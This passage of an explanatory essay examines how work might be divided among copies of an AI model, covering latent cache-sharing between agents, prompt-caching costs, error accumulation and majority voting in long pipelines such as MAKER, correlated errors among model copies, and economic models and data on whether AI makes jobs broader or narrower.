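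They tested this with three agents debating maths problems for two rounds. On the harder of two problem sets, the small model Qwen3-1.7B got 44% right alone, 76% in a fine-tuned team that exchanged text, and 93% with the new method. However, Llama 3 8B did slightly worse with the new method than the text team on the easier set. More importantly, the experiment shows only that latent communication can improve a debate. Every agent had the whole problem from the start, so none had to take over work it hadn't seen.

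Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built something closer to a pipeline, in which the planner, critic, refiner and solver were all copies of one model. Each copy passed the next its key-value cache, the numbers a model stores for every token so that it doesn't have to process the token again. The next copy put this cache in front of its own and continued as though it had done the earlier work itself. This used 71 to 84% fewer output tokens than pipelines that passed text and ran about four times as fast. On easy science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 98.8% with 490 tokens per question, against 99.1% with 2,085 tokens when the copies exchanged text.

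These gains don't prove that the later copies used what the earlier ones had worked out. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by giving the later copy a cache from a different question. On school maths problems, Qwen3-8B got 93.7% right whether the cache came from the same question or a different one, so the earlier work on that problem made no detectable difference.

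They then gave the sender four made-up facts, one of which the receiver needed to answer a multiple-choice question. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache of irrelevant facts, it got about 24% right, about the same as guessing. The method can therefore carry information that the receiver lacks, which a hand-off requires. But four short facts also fit easily into a text message. Another model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, got about 85% right from the cache and almost 100% when given the facts as text in its prompt.

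Identical weights are an advantage for this kind of hand-off because copies can use one another's caches directly, while different models generally need translation, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trained a network to translate caches between models and reported about 3 to 5% higher accuracy than with text. But when Cheng and colleagues tried one released version on their made-up facts, they could not detect that any got through. A firm that fine-tuned a separate copy for each stage might lose some of the advantage of identical weights.

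The most encouraging result for hand-offs comes from the CacheBack system. Three agents each read different Wikipedia pages and passed what they had learned to a fourth, which had to answer a question. The system used the question to choose which parts of each cache to send. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) reports that it discarded 94% of the cache positions and was still faster and more accurate than agents of the same size that wrote reports. But the selection depends on knowing the question, and in the shop example nobody would have asked about Sundays until the lease turned up.

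Most firms couldn't use these methods yet. They require access to a model's internal states, which Zheng and colleagues note may not be possible with closed models. Cheng and colleagues point out that the methods also leave no transcript for a person to read, so it would be hard to find which stage introduced a mistake. And a complete cache is so large that *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) focuses on compressing it.

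### The price of giving every stage the whole file

A firm can estimate the cost of forking and rereading because both use ordinary text. Suppose a job has ten stages and 200,000 tokens of background, and the firm uses Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million tokens read, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If every stage reads all the background, the firm pays $16 to read 2 million tokens. If one instance reads the background once and does the whole job, the firm pays $1.60 for that reading.

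The firm could instead give each stage its own 10,000-token summary. An instance would first have to read the background ($1.60) and write the ten summaries ($4). Reading them would cost another $0.80, for a total of $6.40, not counting any losses from what the summaries omit.

Caching changes these figures because much of what an agent sends at each turn is text it has sent before. Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide explains that the company stores its processing of recent requests and reuses it when a new request begins with the same text. The company charges much less for the matching part and processes only the rest in full.

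Reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens with Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal price. Storing text in the cache costs more than the normal price. Anthropic charged 1.25 times the normal price for five minutes of storage on the previous generation of models, and the same multiple would make it $10 per million tokens for Fable 5.2. The background would then cost $2 in the first stage and $0.04 in each of the other nine.

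| How the ten stages get the background | Cost |
|---|---|
| Each reads all of it, without caching | $16.00 |
| Each reads its own summary | $6.40, plus the cost of omissions |
| Each reads all of it, with caching | $2.36 |
| One instance reads it once and does every stage | $1.60 |

The last row understates the cost of the single instance, because it assumes the whole job takes one request. If the instance makes ten requests, it has to send the background ten times, so it also costs $2.36 with caching. Caching therefore removes almost all the extra cost of giving the background to ten instances.

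Caching works only if the requests for each stage begin with exactly the same tokens, so the background must come before any instructions that differ between stages. If each request began with its own job description, the firm would store the background ten times and pay $20, more than without caching. Each model also has its own cache, so a firm that uses a cheaper model for the easier stages has to pay to process the background again. And if a person spends ten minutes checking the work between stages, a five-minute cache will expire. The firm could instead pay for an hour's storage, which Anthropic has priced at twice the normal rate, and the total would be $3.56.

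The saving also depends on the provider. At the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the same ten stages would cost $20 without caching and $4.30 with it. OpenAI doubles its input and cache rates for requests of more than 272,000 tokens, so a job can jump in price if it adds a lot of material to its background.

Summaries become more attractive if each stage takes many turns. With twenty turns per stage, sending the full background each time would cost $9.96 with caching, against $6.98 for making and using the summaries. But if each of the ten summaries had a 5% chance of omitting something important, the firm would average half an omission per job. The summaries would then be cheaper only if fixing an omission cost less than about $6. Paying an engineer just to find out what had gone wrong could easily cost more than that.

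### Why full copying produces generalists

An instance that receives the whole context can do more than its own stage. Suppose each of the ten instances passes everything it has read and written to the next. The seventh has the same weights as the sixth and the sixth's whole context, so it could have done the sixth stage equally well, and it could go on to do the eighth. In effect, one worker is doing the whole job, and the firm starts a new instance at each boundary. Zou and colleagues prove a similar result for latent communication, where receiving an earlier agent's cache is equivalent to receiving its output directly as input.

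The firm also loses the benefits of a narrow context, because the last instance carries all the material from the previous nine stages. If the firm cuts some of that material to keep the later stages focused, someone has to decide what those stages won't need, and the Sunday assumption may be lost again. Handing the work to a fork doesn't provide a fresh opinion either. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that when a user asks for a check, Claude may give the job to a copy of the conversation that produced the work.

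Full copying is more useful when parts of a job can be done at the same time. Ten forks that all know the whole business plan can each examine a possible site for the shop, and together they finish much sooner than one instance would. But each fork researches, analyses and assesses its own site from beginning to end, so the firm gains ten generalists working in parallel and still has to compare their reports.

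## Do errors accumulate along a line of identical workers?

De Prony's human computers calculated each logarithm from the one before. A wrong addition therefore spoiled every later entry until the next fresh starting number, which could be two hundred entries away. An AI pipeline has the same weakness if each stage uses the previous stage's output without checking it.

If each of s steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability pˢ. With 99.9% reliability per step, a job of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a job of 10,000 steps succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. Office pipelines are much shorter, but their stages are less reliable. Twenty stages at 98% each give a 67% chance of a correct result. The formula assumes that nobody repairs a mistake later. If later stages fixed half the mistakes, the chance of a correct result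 after twenty stages would rise to 82%.

The same multiplication applies to one instance that does all the steps itself. Splitting the job changes the result only by changing p, which a narrower context may raise and a hand-off may lower. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) works out that giving each step to a separate agent is eventually more reliable than using one agent only if the reliability a single agent loses per step late in a long run exceeds the loss from one hand-off. Otherwise, giving each agent several steps may still be more reliable than using one agent, because it requires fewer hand-offs. In one example, agents that do one step each never beat the single agent, but agents that do two steps each first beat it on a run of 26 steps.

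### One agent for each move

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this kind of splitting to an extreme with a system called MAKER. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so twenty disks take at least 1,048,575. Leading models of the time, working alone, usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed with more.

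A short computer program can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues wanted to know whether AI agents could follow a known plan for a very long time, so they gave every agent the method. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place.

Each agent was an instance of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and made a single move. It received the method, the previous move and the position of every disk, and returned the next move and the new positions. At least three agents attempted each move, and the system added more until one answer led every other by three votes. It then passed the winning positions, but none of the earlier history, to the agents for the next move.

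The system also threw out any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. Roughly one in ten answers over about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones, because confused agents tended to repeat the same reasoning. The format check required each of the twenty disks to appear exactly once, so it caught some mistakes directly.

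MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The cost of such a run grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because the vote lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Giving each agent more moves would cost more, since two votes would match only if the agents agreed on every move. If each move is 99% reliable and the target is a 95% chance of a perfect solution, the formulae of Meyerson and colleagues imply that a run would cost about twice as much with a hundred moves per agent as with one, and about 17,000 times as much with a thousand.

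That comparison favours splitting more than it should. A single instance could fork before each move, let the forks vote, and continue from the winning answer. It would have to keep a longer context, but it would benefit from frequent votes without handing the job to another worker.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Voting stops when one answer leads by k. If k is 2, the votes might come out right, wrong, right, right, which has probability p³(1 − p). The mirror image (wrong, right, wrong, wrong) has probability (1 − p)³p, so the first sequence is [p/(1 − p)]² times as likely as the second.

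The same holds for any k. Every sequence that the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is [p/(1 − p)]ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Those are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and the chance of an error at each step is

1 / [1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ]

The table applies this to 1,048,575 steps with p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of error per step | Average votes per step | Chance of no error in the whole run |
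|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

With one more vote per step, the job goes from probably failing to almost certainly succeeding. A lead of three was enough for MAKER because its agents made fewer mistakes than this. If each vote is 99.9% reliable, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

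The assumption that all wrong votes go to the same answer is pessimistic, since in practice they may split. But the formula also treats every step as equally hard and every vote as independent, which is optimistic.

### When every copy favours the wrong answer

Suppose that all the copies give the same wrong answer on one step in a million. Voting cannot correct those errors, so the chance of completing 1,048,575 steps without an error is at most 0.999999 raised to the power 1,048,575, or about 35%.

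Voting can fail even when the copies don't all agree. If each vote on a difficult step has a 60% chance of being right, raising the lead an answer needs to win from three votes to ten cuts the chance of an error from 23% to 2%. If each vote has only a 40% chance of being right, the same change raises the chance of an error from 77% to 98%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the error rate of majority voting approaches the share of situations in which a vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

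The one step in MAKER that looked dangerous was move 10,241, which took 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some agents took the first number in the list as the top disk and tried to put disk 13 on top of disk 14, which was at the bottom of a pile. They also wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the wrong vote, and the right answer won in the end. Mistakes on this puzzle were otherwise fairly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times.

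Voting can fail even on much shorter puzzles. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap ends of a row by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes only 195 moves with thirteen pieces of each colour. With one-move agents running the model o4-mini and a required lead of three votes, the success rate was 76% with eleven pieces of each colour, 16% with twelve and zero with thirteen. The agents almost never got most moves wrong, but on a few moves more than half their answers were wrong. Usually the model had left out a piece when copying a long row of identical pieces. A program that counted the pieces would have caught this, so a simple mechanical test can help in cases where adding votes doesn't.

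Pushkin and Abbé had more success when they made the stages less separate. If the first votes on a move disagreed, agents predicted eight moves ahead, some of them starting from the previous position, and the system combined their predictions for the disputed move. With thirteen pieces of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero to 76%, but it used nearly five times as many tokens. Some moves that the model often got wrong when they came first were easy when it started from an earlier position, so the narrowest possible context had left out something useful.

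### How often copies make the same mistake

Mistakes that several workers make together because they share the cause are correlated errors. If the errors of N workers have an average correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always err together, their combined answer is worth roughly as much as that of

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent workers. However large N becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand workers are worth no more than two independent ones.

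Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much error falls when copies of a model average their answers. They gave fifteen models, in teams of up to thirty copies, 529 questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. For the typical model, averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7%. If the copies' answers had scattered randomly around the true value, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79%. Instead, they scattered randomly around a wrong value that the copies shared. Three rounds of debate reduced the scatter by 93% but left the shared error in place.

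These were fairly small models with reasoning switched off, but other researchers have also found substantial correlations. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares copies of one model with panels of different models on reasoning problems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites earlier figures for human forecasters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten AI judges (models that assess other models' answers).

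| Workers | Correlation of errors | What ten of them are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, estimating (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Different models, estimating (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Copies of one model, reasoning (*LLMs as a Jury*) | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Models from different families, reasoning (*LLMs as a Jury*) | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Models from three companies, forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |
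| People, forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.7 to 5.3 |
| AI judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The rows measure different kinds of error, so comparisons are safest within a single source. The correlations also partly reflect the questions, since a hard question raises everyone's error rate. Still, copies of one model make more similar mistakes than different models do, and the forecasting models' mistakes are more alike than people's. A firm that replaces a varied staff with copies may make fewer mistakes, but it is less likely to notice the ones it makes.

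Similar evidence comes from tasks closer to office work. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models plan disaster responses by choosing from 26 software tools and linking them together. In one run, a single plan from Qwen3.5-9B was right on 107 of 183 tasks. Voting among four plans raised this to about 125. Adding thirty more plans per task barely changed the result, although by then at least one plan was right on 159 tasks. On 25 tasks, voting chose a wrong plan over a correct one in two separate runs, and on 24 of those tasks it chose the same wrong plan both times.

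*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on legal documents and found that taking a vote among the answers to three identical requests tripled the cost but changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted how individual people would vote and gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of them. When a model is that consistent, asking it the same question again mostly produces the same mistakes.

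### Does mixing models or roles help?

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two agents with different models and different role prompts averaged 67.7% on seven tests, while sixteen identical agents averaged 65.3%. Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members.

Most of this diversity is unavailable to a firm that uses only one model. When Yang and colleagues changed only the roles given to copies of one model, for example by calling one copy an expert mathematician and another a careful logician, the best voting score rose from 65.5% to 66.0%. Mixing models without changing the roles raised it to 71.5%, and changing both raised it to 76.9%. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) also found no benefit from assigning copies different strategies for competition mathematics.

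The scores for identical agents are averages over three small models, including the weaker ones, so they don't show that a mixed team beats copies of the best model. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on their estimation questions. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

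Mixing different models can help a lot when they are about equally good. On a set of hard competition problems, *LLMs as a Jury* reports gains of 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points for mixed groups over copies of one model with the same average accuracy.

It may become harder to find models that fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, though on just 62 questions. A firm would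 have to measure the correlation on its own work.

Comparing models two at a time can mislead us about how often they all fail together, which matters because a vote can't choose a right answer that no model has given. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and any two fail together on a quarter. Each pair looks independent, yet all three could fail together on as many as a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a large pool failed together on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, whereas their pairwise correlations implied about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems.

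A firm that mixes models also gives up some of the savings from copying, such as sharing caches and testing prompts on only one model.

### What the puzzle has and most office work lacks

The agents in MAKER did not have to work out how to divide the job, because the puzzle comes in single moves and the prompt contained the method. In research or design, choosing the steps is a large part of the work. In an early test of whether agents can do this, Meyerson and colleagues had them propose ways to split up a multiplication and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit multiplication in the test right and 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication also has well-known rules for dividing it into parts.

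Each agent also received all the information it needed about the job so far, which was just the position of the disks and the last move. It didn't need to know why an earlier agent had made its choice. An incomplete hand-off, however, can cause correlated errors even if the copies reason perfectly. If the planned shop's sales forecast is passed on without its assumption about Sunday opening, every copy that votes on the lease will lack that fact, and they may all choose the wrong lease.

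Finally, each move had one right answer, so the system could count votes by looking for exact matches. Ten good drafts of a contract clause will all be different. Someone has to decide which drafts are equivalent, and an AI model given that job may share the drafters' mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes. When Chen and colleagues gave a model descriptions of the tools and had it check the winning plans, it corrected 90 wrong choices but overturned 175 right ones. A test that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as running a program or using a proof checker, can reject a mistake that every copy makes.

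Some routine office work does resemble the puzzle. An insurance claim might go through twenty fixed checks, each with a right answer and all the documents attached, and voting would remove most of the random mistakes. But if every copy misapplies a rule to 1% of claims at each check, about 18% of claims will contain an error, no matter how many copies vote. Because the copies all make the same mistake, though, someone who finds it in a sample of finished claims may be able to correct every copy with one change to the instructions.

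## When AI takes over some steps, do firms divide work more finely or less?

A firm that has AI make all twenty checks on an insurance claim still has to decide when a person should review the results. An employee could review the claim after every check, which takes a lot of time, or only at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled the later checks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer, John Horton, Nicole Immorlica, Brendan Lucier and Peyman Shahidi, models this choice, along with which steps a firm should give to AI and how it should then divide the remaining work among its employees.

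### Checking only the last step

In the model, a product requires a fixed sequence of steps, each of which is manual, augmented or automated. A person does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks it. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes it unchecked to another AI step. An AI chain is a run of consecutive AI steps that ends with a check, so every step except the last is automated.

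For example, a data scientist might decide what question to answer, then ask AI to find the data, analyse them and draft a report. If she checks only the report before presenting it, those three steps form a chain.

If AI succeeds at a step with probability q, the worker needs 1/q attempts on average. If it takes t minutes to instruct the AI and check one attempt, the step costs t/q minutes. An attempt at a chain succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, so a chain of n steps costs

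tₙ / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

minutes, where tₙ is the time for instructing and checking at the last step. Errors compound along the chain and raise the number of attempts, but each attempt still needs only one check.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, which might be collecting sales figures, deciding which are comparable, and drafting a summary. The table treats the example's units of time as minutes.

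| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Comparing | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Drafting | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step goes to whoever is better at it, a person collects and compares the figures and AI drafts the summary, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. If AI does all three steps in a single chain, the task takes an average of 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. About three-quarters of the attempts fail, but the chain is still faster because each attempt takes only four minutes and success takes nearly four attempts on average.

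AI ends up comparing the figures, even though a person is much better at it, because the short check at the end can then cover the collecting too. For the comparing and drafting alone, using AI for both would take 14.8 minutes, against 10.4 if a person did the comparing. But if a person did the comparing, someone would also have to collect the figures by hand or spend 25 minutes checking them. Every extra stage with its own check has this disadvantage, so checking once favours long runs of AI steps.

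The chain saves time only if a quick look at the summary is enough to tell whether the figures behind it are wrong. If the final check took more than about nine minutes, the chain would be slower than giving each step to whoever is better at it. Demirer and colleagues accept that a longer chain may take longer to check, but point out that adding a step is still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less time than the step would on its own. That is plausible for a program, which either runs or doesn't, but less so for the planned shop's sales forecast, where the total could look fine even if the forecaster had wrongly assumed the shop would open on Sundays.

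The formula also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, but copies of one model often repeat their mistakes. Suppose instead that the first attempt shows whether AI can do this particular job. A worker who tries the chain once, and falls back on the 35.4-minute arrangement if it fails, takes about 30 minutes on average. The chain is still worth trying, but it saves 5 minutes rather than 20.

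### How long should a chain be?

Suppose a job has ten steps, AI is equally reliable at all of them, and checking takes ten minutes wherever it happens. The formula gives these average times in minutes:

| Reliability of each step | Check after every step | Check once at the end | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 143 | 354 | 99 (four chains of two or three steps) |
| 80% | 125 | 93 | 61 (two chains of five steps) |
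| 90% | 111 | 29 | 29 (one chain) |
| 98% | 102 | 12 | 12 (one chain) |

On a longer job, the best chain length is about 1/(−ln q) steps, where q is the reliability of each step. This is roughly 3 steps at 70% reliability, 9 or 10 at 90%, and 50 at 98%. As models improve, a firm that follows this rule should therefore have people check less often and cover more work in each check.

The change can be sudden. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a job has an easy step and a step that is as difficult for AI as eleven easy ones. When AI's success rate on the easy step rises from 80% to 90%, the time the job takes falls only from 11 minutes to 10.4. A further rise to 95% cuts it to 7.4 minutes, because chaining the two steps becomes worthwhile at around 92%. A firm might see little benefit from several better models and then have good reason to reorganise the job when the next one arrives.

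The order of the steps also matters. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, AI does two of a job's steps fairly well and two badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm should do all four by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, one check can cover both, and the job takes 24.2 minutes. The share of a job's steps that AI can do therefore doesn't reliably predict how much of the job a firm will give it.

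### Wages, hand-offs and the breadth of jobs

So far, the firm has kept its employees in their existing jobs, but in the long run it can also change which tasks each employee does. Demirer and colleagues assume that pay rises with the skills a job requires, and that the firm pays for all of those skills all of the time. For instance, a professor earns a professor's wage even while wiping the board.

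If passing work between people took no time or effort, the firm should give every task to a different worker. Dividing a job leaves the total hours the same, but each worker needs fewer skills and earns less per hour. This is Babbage's argument for the division of labour, and it implies that the professor should have a cleaner wipe the board. However, the professor would have to find the cleaner, explain what to wipe and keep the students waiting, which would take longer than the minute or two it saves.

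In the model, handing work from one worker to another takes time, which the firm pays for at the wage of the worker who hands it over. How much time depends on where the work is divided. A finished design or a signed specification is easy to pass on, while a half-finished analysis requires a long explanation.

In Demirer and colleagues' example, with wages scaled up to dollars, task A takes one hour and requires skills that cost $30 an hour. Task B takes two hours at $10 an hour, and task C takes two hours at $20. A worker with the skills for all three earns $60 an hour, or $300 for the five hours. Three specialists would cost $90 if hand-offs took no time, but the hand-off after A takes three hours and the one after B takes half an hour. The last two columns of the table show two ways AI might change the example. In one, AI lowers the cost of the skills A requires from $30 an hour to $10.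 In the other, AI reduces C to a 12-minute check that adds $2 to the hourly wage.

| Jobs | Without hand-off costs | With hand-off costs | AI makes A less skilled | AI reduces C to a quick check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | $90 | $185 | $105 | $145 |
| A and B together, C separate | $160 | $180 | $110 | $140 |
| A separate, B and C together | $150 | $240 | $160 | $146 |
| All three together | $300 | $300 | $200 | $134 |

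When handing off work takes time, it is best to combine steps A and B in one job, because nobody then has to spend three hours explaining A. If AI reduces the skill A requires, a lower-paid worker can do the explaining, and three narrow jobs become best. If AI shrinks C instead, one worker can take it on for very little extra pay, and a single broad job is best.

AI can therefore make jobs broader or narrower. When tasks take less skill and time, it becomes cheaper to combine jobs, but also to pay people to hand work over. AI may also shorten the hand-off itself, for example by summarising one worker's progress for the next, which favours narrower jobs. The model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower, because that depends on the size of each effect, which Demirer and colleagues leave to be measured.

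Their assumption that wages rise by the full cost of every added skill exaggerates the savings from specialists, because skills overlap. A lawyer who can negotiate a contract already has most of the skills needed to draft one. But the general argument holds as long as each added task requires some further skill. Gans models the loss of context between workers, and finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces and can widen it when running the machine requires context that the worker already has.

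### When every worker is a copy

The model only has job boundaries between people. Within a chain, it doesn't distinguish between one AI instance that does ten steps and ten instances that do one step each. A firm with long chains could therefore be dividing the AI's work very finely or not at all, and its employees might not notice the difference.

Without wage differences, the model's reason for dividing jobs doesn't apply to copies. If they worked at the speeds in the example, one copy would need five hours. Two would need 5½ hours in total with a hand-off after B, and three would need 8½. Even if hand-offs took no time, the total would still be five hours.

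The argument about checking also applies to a process run entirely by AI, but the cost of the AI's own work has to be added. That cost is zero in the model and nearly zero for an employee with a subscription, but a firm that pays for tokens pays again each time it repeats a failed run, so long runs are riskier. Suppose every step is 90% reliable, a check catches every error, and a failed check means repeating all the steps since the last one. If a check costs ten times as much as a step, the firm should check every six steps. If it costs the same as a step, the firm should check every three, and if it costs a tenth as much, after every step.

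It makes sense to check an AI's work often when the tests are automated and cheap, as in MAKER, and less often when each check requires an expensive human review. In both cases, one AI instance can do all the steps, pausing for each check.

### Do real workflows contain AI chains?

Demirer and colleagues tested only the short-run part of the model because they thought firms hadn't had enough time to redesign jobs around AI. They needed to know which steps AI could speed up, which steps people were using it for, and what order the steps come in. For 872 occupations, they took task lists from O\*NET and had GPT-5-mini put each list in a sensible order. They also used 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, for which practitioners had written down the order of the steps.

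The data on AI use came from conversations with Anthropic's Claude that researchers had matched to O\*NET tasks. By this measure, people were using AI for 13% of the tasks in the occupations. For the business processes, Demirer and colleagues labeled each step the same way as the O\*NET task with the most similar description, and only 4% of steps were labeled as done by AI.

The AI steps tended to be next to each other. Runs of them averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, longer than in random shuffles of the steps or labels. But most of these "chains" were only one augmented step long, too short to save any checking.

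Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or after. Part of this difference arose because some occupations use AI more than others. With controls for the type of occupation or task, the difference fell to between 4 and 6 points, and AI doing a task two places away had no detectable effect.

The evidence on scattered steps is mixed. Among business processes with the same share of steps that AI could speed up, those with steps one standard deviation more scattered used AI about a third of a standard deviation less. Occupations showed no clear effect. Demirer and colleagues suspect that this is because they had to use a model to estimate the order of tasks in occupations, whereas practitioners had recorded the order of steps in the business processes.

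These correlations don't show that anyone checked only the last step. A person might use Claude for two neighbouring tasks on different days and check both. Matching by description could also produce runs in the business processes, because neighbouring steps often involve similar work and may get the same label. The usage data were published in early 2025, when agents could do much less on their own, so the short runs are weak evidence about how firms use AI now.

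### Broader projects on a freelance site

Data on freelance work come closer to showing whether AI changes how broad jobs are. A client who posts a project on the freelance site Upwork decides which tasks to buy together from one person. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, which OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, compares AI-related posts with others. A post counts as AI-related if it asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or involves improving AI output. An AI model sorted the posts.

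| | AI-related posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of different tasks | 3.35 | 3.19 |
| Share of task pairs that were uncommon before generative AI | 8.4% | 2.4% |

The difference in breadth is only about 5%. AI-related posts more often had three or four tasks and less often one or two, but they were no more likely to have five or more. The difference in how tasks are combined is larger, based on a sample of about 104,000 recent posts. A pair of tasks counted as uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 posts before generative AI. In nearly all the uncommon pairs in AI-related posts, each task was already familiar on its own. The largest group paired an AI task with a traditional one, such as generating video with AI and editing it.

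AI-related projects were also larger. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other projects in the same category and month. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, while the hourly rates clients offered were only 1.5% higher. Clients seem to be buying more work from one person.

This is some evidence for broader jobs, but it doesn't show that AI made them broader. The study compares different projects, so it can't show whether a client who once hired three freelancers now hires one. Building a chatbot and connecting it to a company's website may simply be a bigger project than designing a logo, and the 5% difference in the number of tasks isn't adjusted for the category of work. The posts also don't show how many steps the freelancer gives to AI or whether they subcontract any.

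OpenAI analysed more than 800,000 work messages to ChatGPT and found that 43.5% of the job-specific ones concerned a profession other than the user's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says more workers are using ChatGPT to do other people's jobs*. People asked for help with contract reviews, data analysis and faulty websites, particularly in small companies with fewer specialists. A shop manager who reviews a contract with ChatGPT instead of handing it off to a lawyer has a broader job. But the figure leaves out common tasks such as writing and scheduling, and there is no comparison from before ChatGPT to show how much has changed.

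Broader surveys of the labour market don't settle whether firms divide work more finely or less. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) studied 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. From late 2023, the advertised jobs contained less work that AI could do. About 52% of the decline came from firms advertising fewer jobs of the kinds most exposed to AI, and 39.5% from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. So firms are redesigning jobs, but a job can lose one task and gain another without becoming broader or narrower.

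*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) found that Chinese job advertisements increasingly combine technical work with coordination, documentation and compliance. This could mean that jobs are becoming broader, but the researchers warn that employers may just be adding standard phrases. In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found no detectable effect of early AI use on whether workers reported that technology had removed or created tasks in their jobs. Workers who used AI did report more change, but much of the difference reflected their occupations and countries. Of these sources, the freelance data come closest to measuring breadth, and they show only a small difference.

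### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano and colleagues focus on the cost of separating a task from the rest of a job. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can do one of them. The firm can keep the job whole and have the worker use AI as an assistant, or let AI do its task alone and pay a person for the other. If separating the tasks costs little, the job is a weak bundle, and AI makes it narrower. If separating them costs too much, the bundle is strong, and AI makes the worker better at the job without taking a task away.

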